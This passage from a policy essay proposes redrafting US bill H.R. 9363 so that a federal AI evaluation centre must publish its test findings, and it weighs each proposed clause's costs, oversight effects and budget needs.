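Moran's bill protects sensitive reports and lets developers file an initial report and correct it later, on the theory that a company will report sooner if its early mistakes aren't publicized. California's legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests because they could contain information that endangers the public or hampers the response to an incident.

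The EU can't easily defend its secrecy rules by arguing that publication would make developers stop cooperating, because it can compel access. Fairness is a better argument, since an evaluation may be part of an investigation, and publishing a suspicion before the company has replied could do it unjustified damage. This justifies secrecy only until the Commission reaches a decision.

All these arguments apply better to the information companies submit than to a government's own conclusion about a model, but H.R. 9363 and the EU AI Act don't distinguish between the two.

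### Redrafting H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 is the best bill to amend, because it deals with the evaluator itself and a committee has already approved it unanimously. Each change below is followed by its likely cost.

*Within 30 days of the last test in an evaluation, the centre shall publish which model it tested, for which danger and what it concluded, with any signed disagreement from the staff who did the work.*

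This replaces "may" with "shall" and counts the thirty days from the end of testing. The duty falls on the centre instead of the director because the director's post may be vacant, as it was in November 2026. Thirty days will sometimes be too short to check a surprising result, so the centre would publish more mistakes and corrections. Signed dissents may make colleagues less frank with each other.

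*The centre's own results are not information provided by a developer. The developer may read them ten days before publication and publish a reply alongside them.*

This change settles the dispute over consent, but it is also the one most likely to make the centre lose access to models. The redraft could keep the ban on regulatory use to reassure developers. A country that wanted both publication and guaranteed access would have to make testing compulsory, which H.R. 9363 does not do.

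*Anyone who removes part of a finding, or restricts who may read it, shall enter their name, the reason and the date on a public list within five days. Nobody may withhold the conclusion for more than 90 days.*

The wording covers any restriction, including lesser labels such as controlled unclassified information. Its main drawback is that publishing a conclusion could occasionally still be dangerous after 90 days, for instance if a model can attack equipment that takes a year to replace. The clause could let the president extend the delay by personally writing to Congress. Even then, the executive branch would probably object that the clause limits the president's authority over secrets.

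*On the day the centre finishes a finding, it shall send the full text to its two oversight committees, the intelligence committees and the Government Accountability Office. No official may require prior approval.*

The bill's two committees deal mainly with science and commerce, so the redraft adds the committees that routinely handle secrets. Sharing findings with more people makes leaks more likely, and some legislators will use a finding for party advantage. In 1982 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected on constitutional grounds to a proposal that the aviation agency send certain documents to Congress at the same time as to its superiors, arguing that this interfered with the president's control of the executive branch. A president could cite the same argument and ignore the clause, and Congress would then need to use its control of the budget to enforce it.

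*Each year the centre shall test every covered model for each danger named in this Act, and publish a table showing which tests it did not run and why. The director may add a model or a danger at any time, but may remove one only 60 days after telling Congress.*

This makes narrowing visible, but it is expensive. Testing 12 covered models for five dangers (cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, and escape from human control) would take 60 evaluations. If the centre spent its whole $20 million on them, it would have about $333,000 for each and nothing left for its other duties. Obernolte's $100 million would allow about $1.7 million for each. Without the extra money, staff would probably fill the table with quick tests that find little. A developer that refused to supply a model would appear in the table as the reason for a blank entry, which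 gives it some incentive to cooperate.

*The Secretary may remove the director only 30 days after sending Congress the reasons. Any person may sue for a finding that the centre has not published on time.*

The notice period offers limited protection, since a court declined to reinstate inspectors general whom Trump dismissed without notice. Its only significant drawback is a month's delay in removing a bad director. The right to sue is more valuable. It would let journalists enforce the deadline, but it would also let rival companies harass the centre, and the lawsuit over the overdue climate assessment took about 18 months to produce a report.

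Under this version, an instruction like the one CAISI reportedly received in June 2026 would be less likely to work, because legislators would already have every finished finding. Within a month the public would see missed deadlines, or entries on the list of restrictions with officials' names beside them. Officials could still cut the centre's budget or discourage developers from supplying models, but blank entries in the table would show the effect.

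The changes depend on each other, since officials who faced only some of them could classify findings or stop testing, as in the earlier numerical example. The yearly table needs the most money, and the committee left the budget for later. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more funding but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Each change would give someone a reason to oppose a bill that currently has almost no opponents.

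A government could also bypass the centre by having another agency do the testing, as Executive Order 14409 began to do with its classified benchmarks. The redraft would therefore have to apply to any federal body that evaluates a covered model. An intelligence agency would resist publishing even its conclusions, partly because its choice of tests can reveal what it knows about an adversary's weapons. A reasonable compromise would let it keep the tests secret but require it to state, by the same deadline, whether the model had crossed the threshold.
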